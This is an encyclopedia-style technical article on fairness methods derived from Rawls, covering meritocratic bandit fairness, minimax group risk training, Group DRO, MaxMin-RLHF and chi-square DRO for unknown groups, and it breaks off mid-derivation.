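# Rawlsian maximin and minimax fairness in machine learning

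## Rawls's principles and the first learning algorithms named after him

Rawlsian fairness in machine learning is a family of methods that take their standard of fairness from the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles should govern the basic institutions of a society. Starting in 2016, computer scientists worried about discrimination in automated lending, hiring and sentencing turned parts of his answer into mathematical conditions on algorithms. Some used his principle about opportunity, which concerns who gets a position, while others used the idea, usually called maximin, of judging an arrangement by how it treats whoever does worst under it. Both approaches are often called maximin, although the earliest papers never used the term.

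### The principles and the original position

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would have. He called this choice the original position, and the ignorance built into it the veil of ignorance. Someone who does not know whether they will be rich or poor, gifted or not, has no way to tilt the rules in their own favor. Rawls argued that people so placed would agree on the following principles, which Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, gives in their final wording. In order of priority they are:

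1. Equal basic liberties. Everyone has the same claim to an adequate set of basic rights, among them political rights, freedom of conscience and speech, freedom of occupation and the right to hold personal property.
2. Fair equality of opportunity. People with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.
3. The difference principle. Social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society."

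Rawls counted two principles, the second of which combines fair opportunity and the difference principle. He ranked basic liberties above fair opportunity, and fair opportunity above the difference principle. A society therefore may not pursue fair opportunity by encroaching on a basic liberty, as *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out, and it may not improve the income of the poor by closing careers to them.

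Fair equality of opportunity requires much more than an honest selection procedure. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) contrasts it with formal equality of opportunity, under which anyone may apply and the best-qualified applicant wins. A bank or employer can satisfy the formal version on its own. Rawls's version also depends on how applicants came by their qualifications, and a society that took this seriously would need massive redistribution to offset the advantages some families give their children.

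Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst outcome is best. If one society pays its two classes 10 and 60 and another pays them 20 and 30, maximin selects the second. The rule provides one argument from the original position to the difference principle, since a person who might end up at the bottom has reason to care how bad the bottom is. The rule and the principle are distinct, and scholars disagree about how close they are. Freeman defends a reading of the principle on which citizens may decide democratically how much inequality they want, provided that the inequality benefits the least advantaged as much as it can at that level. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana, the legal scholars he answers, hold that society must raise the absolute position of the least advantaged as high as possible, a reading closer to maximin than Freeman's.

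### Loss, group risk and standard training

Applying Rawls's principles to a model requires a measure of how well the model treats people. Machine learning uses the loss, which measures how badly a model did on one case. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, its average is the error rate. A model's group risk is its expected loss on the members of one group. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over all the data, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

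Suppose that 90 percent of cases come from a majority group and 10 percent from a minority group. One model errs on 4 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority, for an average of 6.6 percent. A second model errs on 8 percent of the majority and 12 percent of the minority, for an average of 8.4 percent. ERM selects the first model because its average error is lower. Maximin is called minimax when it is applied to losses, since the goal is then to minimize the largest loss. Minimax selects the second model, whose highest group risk is 12 percent instead of 30.

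### A rule against favoring the worse applicant

The first algorithms named after Rawls use none of that machinery. *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues 2017), first posted in October 2016, models its definition on "fair equality of opportunity" and quotes Rawls's sentence about equal prospects for equal talent. Four of its five authors had already worked out the definition, before it was given a Rawlsian interpretation, in a companion paper, *Fairness in Learning* (2016), whose abstract and introduction don't appeal to Rawls. In the acknowledgments of the Rawlsian paper, they thank the economist Glen Weyl for pointing out the connection. A later 2017 version has a new title and calls the same notion "weakly meritocratic fairness."

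Both papers study bandit problems. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $k$ options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In the running example, a bank receives one loan application a day from each of $k$ groups and grants one loan. It learns only whether the chosen applicant repays. Each application is a list of features $x_j$, and an unknown function $f_j$ maps the features of an applicant from group $j$ to that applicant's expected reward, such as the probability of repayment. The functions may differ between groups. For example, a college degree may predict creditworthiness well in general but poorly in a group whose members mostly grew up without money for college. A bank that used one formula for everybody would then turn away good borrowers.

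Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the functions from the start. It is the expected reward of always choosing the best arm, minus the expected reward of what the learner chose:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_j f_j(x_j^t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i_t}(x_{i_t}^t)\right]$$

where $i_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$. If the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, the learner is learning.

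Now the fairness condition. Write $\pi_j^t$ for the probability that the algorithm picks arm $j$ in round $t$. An algorithm is $\delta$-fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the history of the run, for every round and every pair of arms,

$$\pi_j^t > \pi_{j'}^t \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x_j^t) > f_{j'}(x_{j'}^t).$$

One applicant may have a better chance than another only if that applicant really is better, so two equally good applicants must have equal chances. (The Rawlsian paper's slightly looser wording forbids only favoring a strictly worse applicant.) The condition applies in every round, including the early ones, but does not require equal numbers of loans across groups. Joseph and colleagues defend applying it in every round with the example of an algorithm that always prefers less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists, but rarely has to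 choose between them. A rule that tolerated a small fraction of unfair rounds would allow this algorithm.

Always picking the best applicant satisfies the condition, as long as a fair lottery breaks ties. So does picking uniformly at random. The difficulty is moving from random picks to the best choice without ever favoring someone on insufficient evidence. Standard bandit algorithms do favor some applicants on insufficient evidence. They keep a confidence interval for each arm's reward and play the arm with the highest upper bound, which gives an advantage to arms about which little is known.

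### Chained confidence intervals

The fair algorithm in *Fairness in Learning* uses the same intervals differently. Take four arms with these intervals for their expected reward:

| Arm | Interval | Chained to the top arm? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to 0.8 | yes | 1/3 |
| B | 0.5 to 0.7 | yes, overlaps A | 1/3 |
| C | 0.3 to 0.55 | yes, overlaps B | 1/3 |
| D | 0.1 to 0.2 | no | 0 |

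A has the highest upper limit. B's interval overlaps A's, so B may be as good as A or better, and the algorithm must give them equal chances of being chosen. C's interval overlaps B's, so B and C need equal chances too. A and C must therefore have equal chances, even though their intervals do not overlap and the data already show that A is better than C. D's interval overlaps none of the other three, so the algorithm can safely drop D. In the version without applicant features, where each arm has one fixed average reward, it drops D permanently.

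With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains the true value throughout the run. When this holds, everyone outside the chain is worse than everyone inside it, and everyone inside has the same chance of being chosen, so the algorithm is fair.

Chains slow learning because one arm in the middle can link two others that are plainly different. The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{k^3 T}$, up to logarithms, so its average regret per round drops below a constant only after roughly $k^3$ rounds, whereas ordinary algorithms need about $k$. With 10 arms, that is roughly 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants.

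Joseph and colleagues also proved that no fair algorithm can do better in general. They arranged $k$ arms like rungs on a ladder, each with an average reward that takes one of two values $1/(3k)$ apart, so that each arm has a one-in-four chance of matching the next one exactly. Distinguishing two averages that close takes about $k^2$ observations of an arm. Until then, any neighbors might be equal, so the algorithm has to play all $k$ arms at random and observes each arm only about once in $k$ rounds. It therefore needs about $k^3$ rounds to distinguish the arms, with a constant loss in each round.

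With applicant features, how much fairness slows learning depends on how complicated the functions $f_j$ can be. Joseph and colleagues linked this slowdown to "knows what it knows" learning, in which an algorithm must either predict accurately or output "I don't know," and should rarely do the latter. They showed how to convert such an algorithm into a fair bandit algorithm and back. For linear functions the slowdown is moderate, and the Rawlsian paper reduced it to a factor of at most about $k\sqrt{d}$ over unconstrained learning, where $d$ is the number of features. For functions that check whether an applicant meets every item on an unknown list (degree, clean driving record, no defaults), the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$.

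Joseph and colleagues built an artificial case to test whether the unfairness of ordinary algorithms is more than a technicality. In one of two groups, 90 percent of members belonged to a majority subgroup whose two features always agreed, and the rest belonged to a minority subgroup whose features varied separately. True quality had the same distribution in both subgroups. The researchers simulated a million runs of 25 rounds each. In rounds where a standard algorithm passed over the best candidate, members of the majority subgroup were nearly seven times as likely as members of the minority subgroup to be the ones passed over. The algorithm favored the minority because it had seen fewer people like them, so its intervals for them were wider. The chaining algorithm showed no such pattern, although the fairness definition does not guarantee this, because it compares candidates only within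 a round. This constructed example shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is in real lending.

### When today's decision changes tomorrow's choices

A loan or a hire can change who applies next. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the definition to such decisions. In reinforcement learning, the world is in one of $n$ states, each action brings a reward and moves the world to another state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A firm that recruits from a new part of the applicant pool may lose productivity at first and gain a better pool later. A fairness definition that compared only immediate rewards would forbid that investment. Jabbari and colleagues therefore measured the quality of an action $a$ in state $s$ by $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward from taking $a$ now and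 acting optimally afterward. A fair algorithm may not give an action a higher probability than another whose $Q^*$ is at least as high.

Fairness slows learning much more in this setting than in the bandit case. Their example is a row of states with two actions. "Right" moves one state along the row, and "left" returns to the beginning. Every state gives a reward of 1/2 except the last, which gives either 1/2 or 1. If the last state gives 1/2, both actions are equally good everywhere. If it gives 1, "right" is better. The algorithm can't tell which is true until it visits the last state, so until then fairness requires it to flip a fair coin at every step. With 20 states it needs 19 "rights" in a row, which takes $2^{20}-2$ steps on average, a little over a million. An algorithm free to choose "right" every time gets there in 19 steps. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the required time grows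 like $k^n$, while unconstrained algorithms need time polynomial in $n$.

Letting the probabilities differ slightly does not solve the problem. Under what Jabbari and colleagues call approximate-choice fairness, the probability of choosing a worse action may exceed that of a better one by at most $\alpha$. With two actions and $\alpha = 0.1$, their lower bound still grows by a factor of about 1.67 with each added state.

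Their approximate-action fairness relaxes the comparison of quality instead. An algorithm may favor a worse action if it is worse by at most $\alpha$, so ties and near-ties no longer keep it from favoring one action over another. For this version they designed Fair-E³, based on an earlier algorithm called E³. In a state it has not yet explored enough, Fair-E³ takes a run of random actions, which is always fair. Once it has enough runs from a state to estimate the rewards, the transitions and the $Q^*$ values, it marks the state as known. In known states it discards every action that looks more than $\alpha$ worse than the best, and plans with the rest. If one of these plans is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, it follows that plan to learn more. Otherwise it collects reward in the known states.

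Fair-E³ runs in time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, the exponential factor is $2^{10}$, about a thousand, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, at $\gamma = 0.99$. Jabbari and colleagues proved that every approximate-action fair algorithm has a similar exponential dependence, so a better design would not remove it. They treat the discount factor as a constant, which is standard in theory, but the algorithm is practical only for a decision-maker who does not look far ahead, even though its definition of fairness was meant to take the long term into account.

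### Why the rule is not maximin

Suppose a bank knows that four applicants for a loan have repayment chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. It can satisfy the bandit definition by always choosing the 0.9 applicant, which leaves the 0.1 applicant with no chance against the same competitors. Maximin applied to the applicants' chances of getting the loan would give each of them a one in four chance. The bandit definition protects better candidates against worse ones, but it doesn't require identifying the worst-off person or group and improving their position, and it doesn't use group risk. Hashimoto and colleagues, who later trained models to protect the worst-off group, made the same distinction, describing the bandit papers as concerned with opportunity and their own with distribution.

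Even the protection for better candidates is weak, hence the term "weakly meritocratic". Jabbari and colleagues note that an algorithm can meet the definition while choosing members of group A whenever they are superior and tossing a coin whenever members of group B are superior. They present the definition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. It also takes applicants' present quality as given, whereas Rawls's principle refers to native talent and willingness. Some critics think this distorts fair equality of opportunity.

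The meritocratic definition is still in use, mostly without reference to Rawls. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies it to platforms that distribute attention among video creators, sellers or advertisers. Its version is stricter than that of the 2016 papers because the ordering by merit must hold in every round for every viewer who might have arrived, including those who did not. Zhang and Wang found that when rewards are linear and viewers arrive at random from a fixed population, this requirement raises the lowest achievable regret from order $\log T$ to order $\log^2 T$. This is far milder than the exponential waits in reinforcement learning, partly because one viewer's arrival does not depend on what the platform showed the last one.

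They also found that a seller who tampers with a small amount of feedback can make the algorithm favor one of two equally good arms in a constant share of all rounds. Because the arms are equally good, the platform loses almost nothing and its regret looks normal, so monitoring rewards alone would not reveal the problem. Zhang and Wang's remedy is to explore more and require stronger evidence before favoring an arm, adjusting both to the expected amount of tampering.

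Shahin Jabbari, the first author of the reinforcement learning paper, has since moved away from individual merit. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) cites the earlier result as showing that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximizing utility. This overstates the theorem, because the best policy in the 2016 paper was fair, and the exponential time came from having to learn it fairly. The new paper's constraint limits the gap between two groups' average scores, such as credit scores, after the decisions have taken effect. In a single round, this can cost a lender nearly all of its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can become small if the lender accepts some applicants on whom it expects to lose money now but whose scores it expects to rise.

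## Minimizing the error of the worst-off group when groups are known

Minimax group fairness judges a model by the group it treats worst, the concern that the bandit papers left out. It assumes that every training case carries a group label, such as race or sex. Write $R_g(h)$ for the risk of model $h$ on group $g$ and $H$ for the set of allowed models. The objective is

$$\min_{h \in H} \; \max_{g} \; R_g(h).$$

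Suppose that three groups make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of cases, and that $H$ contains three models with these error rates:

| Model | Group A (70%) | Group B (20%) | Group C (10%) | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 12% | 30% | 8.9% | 30% |
| Y | 8% | 15% | 20% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Z | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Standard training picks X and minimax picks Y. Equal-error fairness picks Z because it is the only model with the same error rate for every group, even though Z has a higher error rate than Y for all three groups.

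An equal-error model never has a lower error on any group than a minimax model from the same class. If the equal-error model has error $e$ on every group, its highest group error is $e$. The minimax model's highest group error is therefore at most $e$, and so is its error on every other group.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed the minimax criterion for classification. They also required the model to do "no unnecessary harm" by being Pareto optimal, which means that no other allowed model is better for one group and at least as good for the rest. If a policy requires equal errors, they suggest starting from the minimax model and deliberately worsening its predictions for the groups that do better. The result is at least as good for every group as any other allowed model with equal errors. With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest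 gap between group errors is also the minimax model, but with three or more, closing the gap can raise the highest group error.

### Training by reweighting

Real model classes are too large to compare in a table. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, search them by treating training as a game between a learner, which chooses models, and a regulator, which decides how much each group counts. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, works as follows:

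1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner trains a model that minimizes the weighted sum of group errors.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \epsilon_k}$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the group's error under the new model and $\eta$ is a step size.
4. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, the output is a random mixture that uses each of the $T$ models with equal probability.

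In the example above, with a step size of 1, the learner starts with X. Five updates raise group C's share of the total weight from 10 to 26 percent. Y has the lowest weighted error once that share passes 23 percent, so the learner switches to Y in the sixth round and keeps choosing it. Y gradually makes up most of the mixture. The learner never picks Z, because no set of positive weights makes Z better than Y. Algorithms that equalize error across groups generally need negative weights, which reward mistakes on the groups that do well. As Diana and colleagues point out, negative weights also turn an easy problem such as linear regression into a hard one.

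With $K$ groups, $T = \ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$ rounds bring the mixture's highest group error within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. For four groups and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 277 rounds, each training a new model. The guarantee assumes that the learner solves every weighted training problem exactly. This is realistic for linear regression, but no efficient method minimizes a classifier's error rate exactly. Diana and colleagues therefore train classifiers on substitute losses and call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in that setting.

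A relaxed version lets the user cap the group errors and minimizes average error under that cap. The regulator adds weight to a group while its error is above the cap and removes the extra weight when it is below. In the example, a cap of 25 percent permits an even mixture of X and Y, with an average error of 9.75 percent instead of Y's 10.6. The guarantee is much weaker, since the same four groups and $\epsilon = 0.05$ now require up to 16.6 million rounds. The cap is essential when the group errors are false positive rates, because a model that never predicts "positive" has a rate of zero for every group.

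Diana and colleagues compared minimax with equal error on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the groups were combinations of race and sex. Under minimax the highest group error was about 0.325, while the equal-error algorithm gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show how well the algorithms optimize, not how they would perform on new defendants. The equal-error algorithm also seems to have fallen short of the best equal-error solution, because adding deliberate mistakes to the minimax model's predictions for the lower-error groups could in principle have equalized the errors at about 0.325.

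They used larger datasets that raise no obvious fairness concerns to test performance on new data. On network traffic data, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on held-out data. Their bound on this difference depends mostly on the size of the smallest group, which is a weakness when the smallest group is the one that needs protection.

### Ties and leximin

Minimax considers only the highest group error, so models can tie. Suppose a fourth model, W, has errors of 11, 12 and 20 percent on groups A, B and C, which ties it with Y at 20 percent. MinimaxFair's relaxed version would break the tie by average error and choose Y, which averages 10.6 percent to W's 12.1. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) question why concern for the disadvantaged should stop after one group. They apply leximin, which minimizes the highest error, then the second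 highest among the remaining candidates, then the third, and so on. The "lexifair" model here is W, because its second-highest error is 12 percent and Y's is 15.

Leximin is very sensitive to small mistakes in estimating group errors. For example, one model might have group errors of 50, 50 and 0 percent, and another 50.2, 0 and 50 percent. Exact leximin uses only the first, because any use of the second raises the highest error. But if noise in the data makes 50.1 percent look like the lowest achievable maximum, an even mixture of the two becomes acceptable, with errors of 50.1, 25 and 25 percent. A mistake of 0.1 percentage points then raises the lowest group error from 0 to 25 percent. Diana and colleagues defined an approximate version of leximin that remains stable under such mistakes. Their algorithms limit the sum of errors over every set of $k$ groups instead of the $k$th-highest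 error, which keeps the optimization manageable.

### Groups that are hard to predict

A group may have a high error because the model fits it poorly or because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available features. Martinez and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the models, a group's squared-error risk splits into two parts. The first is the lowest risk any model could achieve for that group, and the second measures how far the shared model's predictions are from the group's own best predictions. Training can reduce only the second part, but minimax fairness compares groups by their total risk.

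As a result, minimax can choose a model that raises other groups' error in order to lower a noisy group's. Suppose the lowest possible error is 5 percent for group A and 29 percent for group B. Model P has an error of 5 percent on A and 30 percent on B, while model Q has 15 percent on A and 29 percent on B. Minimax chooses Q, which triples A's error to lower B's by one percentage point.

One reply is to compare groups by regret instead of risk:

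$$\text{regret}_g(h) = R_g(h) - \min_{h' \in H} R_g(h').$$

P's regrets are 0 and 1 points and Q's are 10 and 0, so minimizing the highest regret selects P. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, who attribute this objective to a 2022 paper by Agarwal and Zhang, object that a point of regret need not mean the same thing for every group. They propose maximizing the lowest value of

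$$\rho_g(h) = \frac{R_g(h_0) - R_g(h)}{R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g^*)},$$

where $h_0$ is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and $h_g^*$ is the best allowed model for group $g$ alone. A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means that the group does as well as it possibly could.

Their main example is predicting the income of full-time workers in North Dakota from age, where the possible improvement is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74 percent for white workers, leaving white workers worse off than the baseline. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, their regrets are about 1.7 and 1.8, so the method nearly equalized absolute regret. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57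 percent. If the baseline is one of the allowed models, this method can never leave a group worse off than the baseline, because the baseline scores 0 for every group and the chosen model's lowest score must be at least as high.

In the same units, switching from minimax regret to relative improvement helps white workers by about 1.3 but hurts non-white workers by about 2.5. Under relative improvement, a group with little to gain can determine which model is chosen, because a small absolute loss is a large share of its possible improvement. Such a group also makes the objective harder to estimate, since the error in Han and colleagues' guarantee grows as the smallest of the groups' possible improvements shrinks. They recommend their objective when groups differ greatly in how predictable they are, but do not claim that it is always preferable.

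### Why neural networks need regularization

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) brought the minimax objective to large neural networks under the name Group DRO. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains for the worst case over a set of data distributions, here all mixtures of the groups. The worst mixture contains only the worst-off group, so the objective is again the highest group risk. The algorithm resembles MinimaxFair but slightly adjusts a single model in each round instead of training a new one, and it adds less than 5 percent to running time.

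Their groups combined a label with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

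A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group then has a training loss near zero, which satisfies standard training and Group DRO equally well, so the minimax objective has nothing left to improve. The network may still fail on new examples from a small group. Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, restores the conflict between groups during training and makes the choice of objective matter. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or penalized large network parameters, with penalties up to 10,000 times the usual strength. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

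| Data | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, Group DRO had average accuracy 1 to 3 points lower than ERM. Group DRO helped on Waterbirds even without extra regularization, so a near-perfect fit does not always eliminate its benefit.

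A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. When each method's settings were tuned, equal sampling came close to Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0 against 91.4 percent) and CelebA (83.3 against 88.9), but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 percent, below ERM's 66.4. Equal sampling does not account for how hard each group is, whereas Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training. Tuning may be harder in practice than on Waterbirds, where the researchers could build a validation set with enough examples from the rare groups.

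Differentially private training can also make it harder to reduce error for small groups. It limits each person's influence on the model and adds noise, and the limit can cancel the extra weight that minimax gives to a group with high error. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) instead draw more examples from such groups and adjust the limit for each group to keep the privacy guarantee. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss in overall accuracy.

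### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. A single reward model averages over everyone who gave feedback, so a minority with different tastes has little influence. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the average with

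$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $F_u$ is its expected reward according to group $u$, and the last term penalizes departures from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The groups are people with similar preferences, and the method can infer them. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. Each step of language model training then aims to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

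Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small older model, using simulated users. A majority of 80 percent wanted positive movie reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70 to 42 percent. They also compared the trained language models with the original on 50 prompts, again using GPT-4 as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, the less satisfied group preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original's 54.5 to 57.5 percent of the time, while the figure for ordinary RLHF at 10:1 was 45 to 46 percent. However, the MaxMin reward models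 were trained on an even mix of users, and ordinary RLHF on an even mix reached 52 to 54 percent. The advantage on comparable data was therefore about 1 to 6 points, which is weak evidence with only 50 prompts.

The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Its reward models predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would make that group look better off without changing any prediction. So people's choices alone are not enough to determine which group is worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the original model would remove this arbitrary constant.

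Later work has changed how the training is done. *MPO* (2025) points to practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and mixes language models after training instead. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with types of communication as the groups. Standard Group DRO lowered the accuracy of the three smaller Llama models they tested, by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels. Their own version tracks each group's loss over many batches, gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult, and never reduces the weight of easy ones. It raised average label accuracy by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 over standard Group DRO. (Accuracy here is the F1 score, which counts both wrong and missed labels.)

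### Which of these papers invoke Rawls

Much of this work developed without reference to Rawls. Diana and colleagues do not name him in the main text of *Minimax Group Fairness*, even though two of them, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, also co-wrote the Rawlsian bandit paper. They describe minimax as a classical approach from fields such as scheduling and fair division. Sagawa and colleagues do not cite Rawls either, and Chakraborty and colleagues take their "Egalitarian rule" from the economist Amartya Sen. Other researchers have since made the connection. Han and colleagues call Group DRO "Rawlsian," and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite Rawls for what they call his "max-min criterion."

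In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) start from Rawls and propose a "Rawls classifier" that minimizes the highest error over groups defined by both a protected attribute and the true outcome. If only 10 percent of the people with some protected attribute would repay a loan, a bank could reject them all and still be 90 percent accurate. The Rawls classifier prevents this because the creditworthy people among them count as a separate group, which would have 100 percent error. Shah and colleagues proved that the best such classifier applies one threshold to a single score for everyone. The score weighs the evidence that a person belongs to each of the worst-off groups. Unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer, at least one group with each true outcome has the highest error. Computing the ideal score requires knowing the full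 data distribution, so their practical method keeps an existing model's scores or internal features and changes only the decision rule.

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives the minimax objective from the original position. One player designs a world, and an opponent decides which inhabitant the designer will become. Since the opponent will choose the worst position, the designer's best strategy is to make that position as good as possible. MinimaxFair has the same structure, with the learner as designer and the regulator as opponent. Cousins also considers weaker opponents, who can choose only among certain lotteries over positions, which gives the designer reason to care about the other inhabitants too. The resulting objectives range from protecting only the worst-off to maximizing the average.

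## Protecting the worst-off group when groups are unknown

Minimax training as described so far needs a group label for every case, but those labels are often unavailable. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex, and the developer of a speech recognizer rarely knows which users have which accent. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) tried to protect the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it, or even how many groups exist. They describe their work as "a direct instantiation of John Rawls' theory on distributive justice and stability," and treat predictive accuracy as the resource that users share. On their reading, Rawls thought that helping the worst-off group makes an arrangement stable, because minorities then have reason to keep it going. Software users likewise have less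 reason to stay if the software works badly for them, and they can stop using it.

### How standard training can drive a group away

In their model, a developer retrains in every round on data from the current users. Write $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ for the newcomers who join the group each round, and $\nu$ for the retention function, which gives the share of users who stay at a given level of risk. Then

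$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k,$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the model in use. A group with a higher risk loses more users and supplies less of the next training set, so it counts for less in the average that ERM minimizes. Its risk then rises further. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

It can begin from perfect equality. Suppose half the users sit at −1 and half at 1, the model is a single number $\theta$, and a user at $z$ has loss $(\theta - z)^2$. ERM picks the average, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Let the retention function be $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so that about 37 percent of users stay each round. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a state in which $k$ groups have equal size and equal risk $R$ is unstable whenever

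$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^\top\big) > \frac{k\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the groups' risks respond to a change in the mix of users. $\nabla L$ contains the slope of each group's risk, $H$ is the curvature of the average risk, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The right side is small when users are quick to leave over a rise in risk. Here the slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, which makes the fair solution unstable.

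With 632 newcomers per group per round, for instance, each group would hold steady at 1,000 users. If chance makes the numbers 1,010 and 990, the average moves slightly toward the larger group, and the next round has about 1,011 and 989. The gap grows by roughly 10 percent a round at first, and the model drifts toward the larger group's position. The problem is worse when the loss is the absolute distance, because the best $\theta$ is then the median, which jumps all the way to the larger group as soon as the two differ in size, whatever the retention function.

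### Covering every group above a minimum size

Without labels, the developer can't compute any group's risk, but can assume that every group worth protecting has at least some minimum share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the users. Hashimoto and colleagues turn this assumption into a form of DRO. They consider every reweighting $Q$ of the data distribution $P$ that satisfies

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2 dP \;\le\; r.$$

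The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the weight a case has under $Q$ relative to its weight in the data. These distributions form a "chi-square ball" of radius $r$ around $P$. Each group is a reweighting of the data, with its members weighted up and other people weighted down or left out. If the ball is large enough to contain every group above the minimum share, the worst expected loss in the ball is an upper bound on the risk of each such group, and training can lower that bound.

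Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, which is 16 for a minimum share of 0.2. A radius of 4 is already enough. A group with share $\alpha$ can give no case more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, because the group's members are part of the data. Writing $w$ for this relative weight and $P_k$ for the group's distribution,

$$D_{\chi^2}(P_k \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[w] - 1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

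For a share of 0.2, the bound is 4. A ball of the published radius, 16, contains every group with a share of at least 1/17, or about 6 percent, so training is more cautious than the stated minimum requires.

Searching through all these distributions would be awkward, but the worst expected loss has an equivalent "dual" form:

$$\min_{\eta}\; \left\{ \sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}.$$

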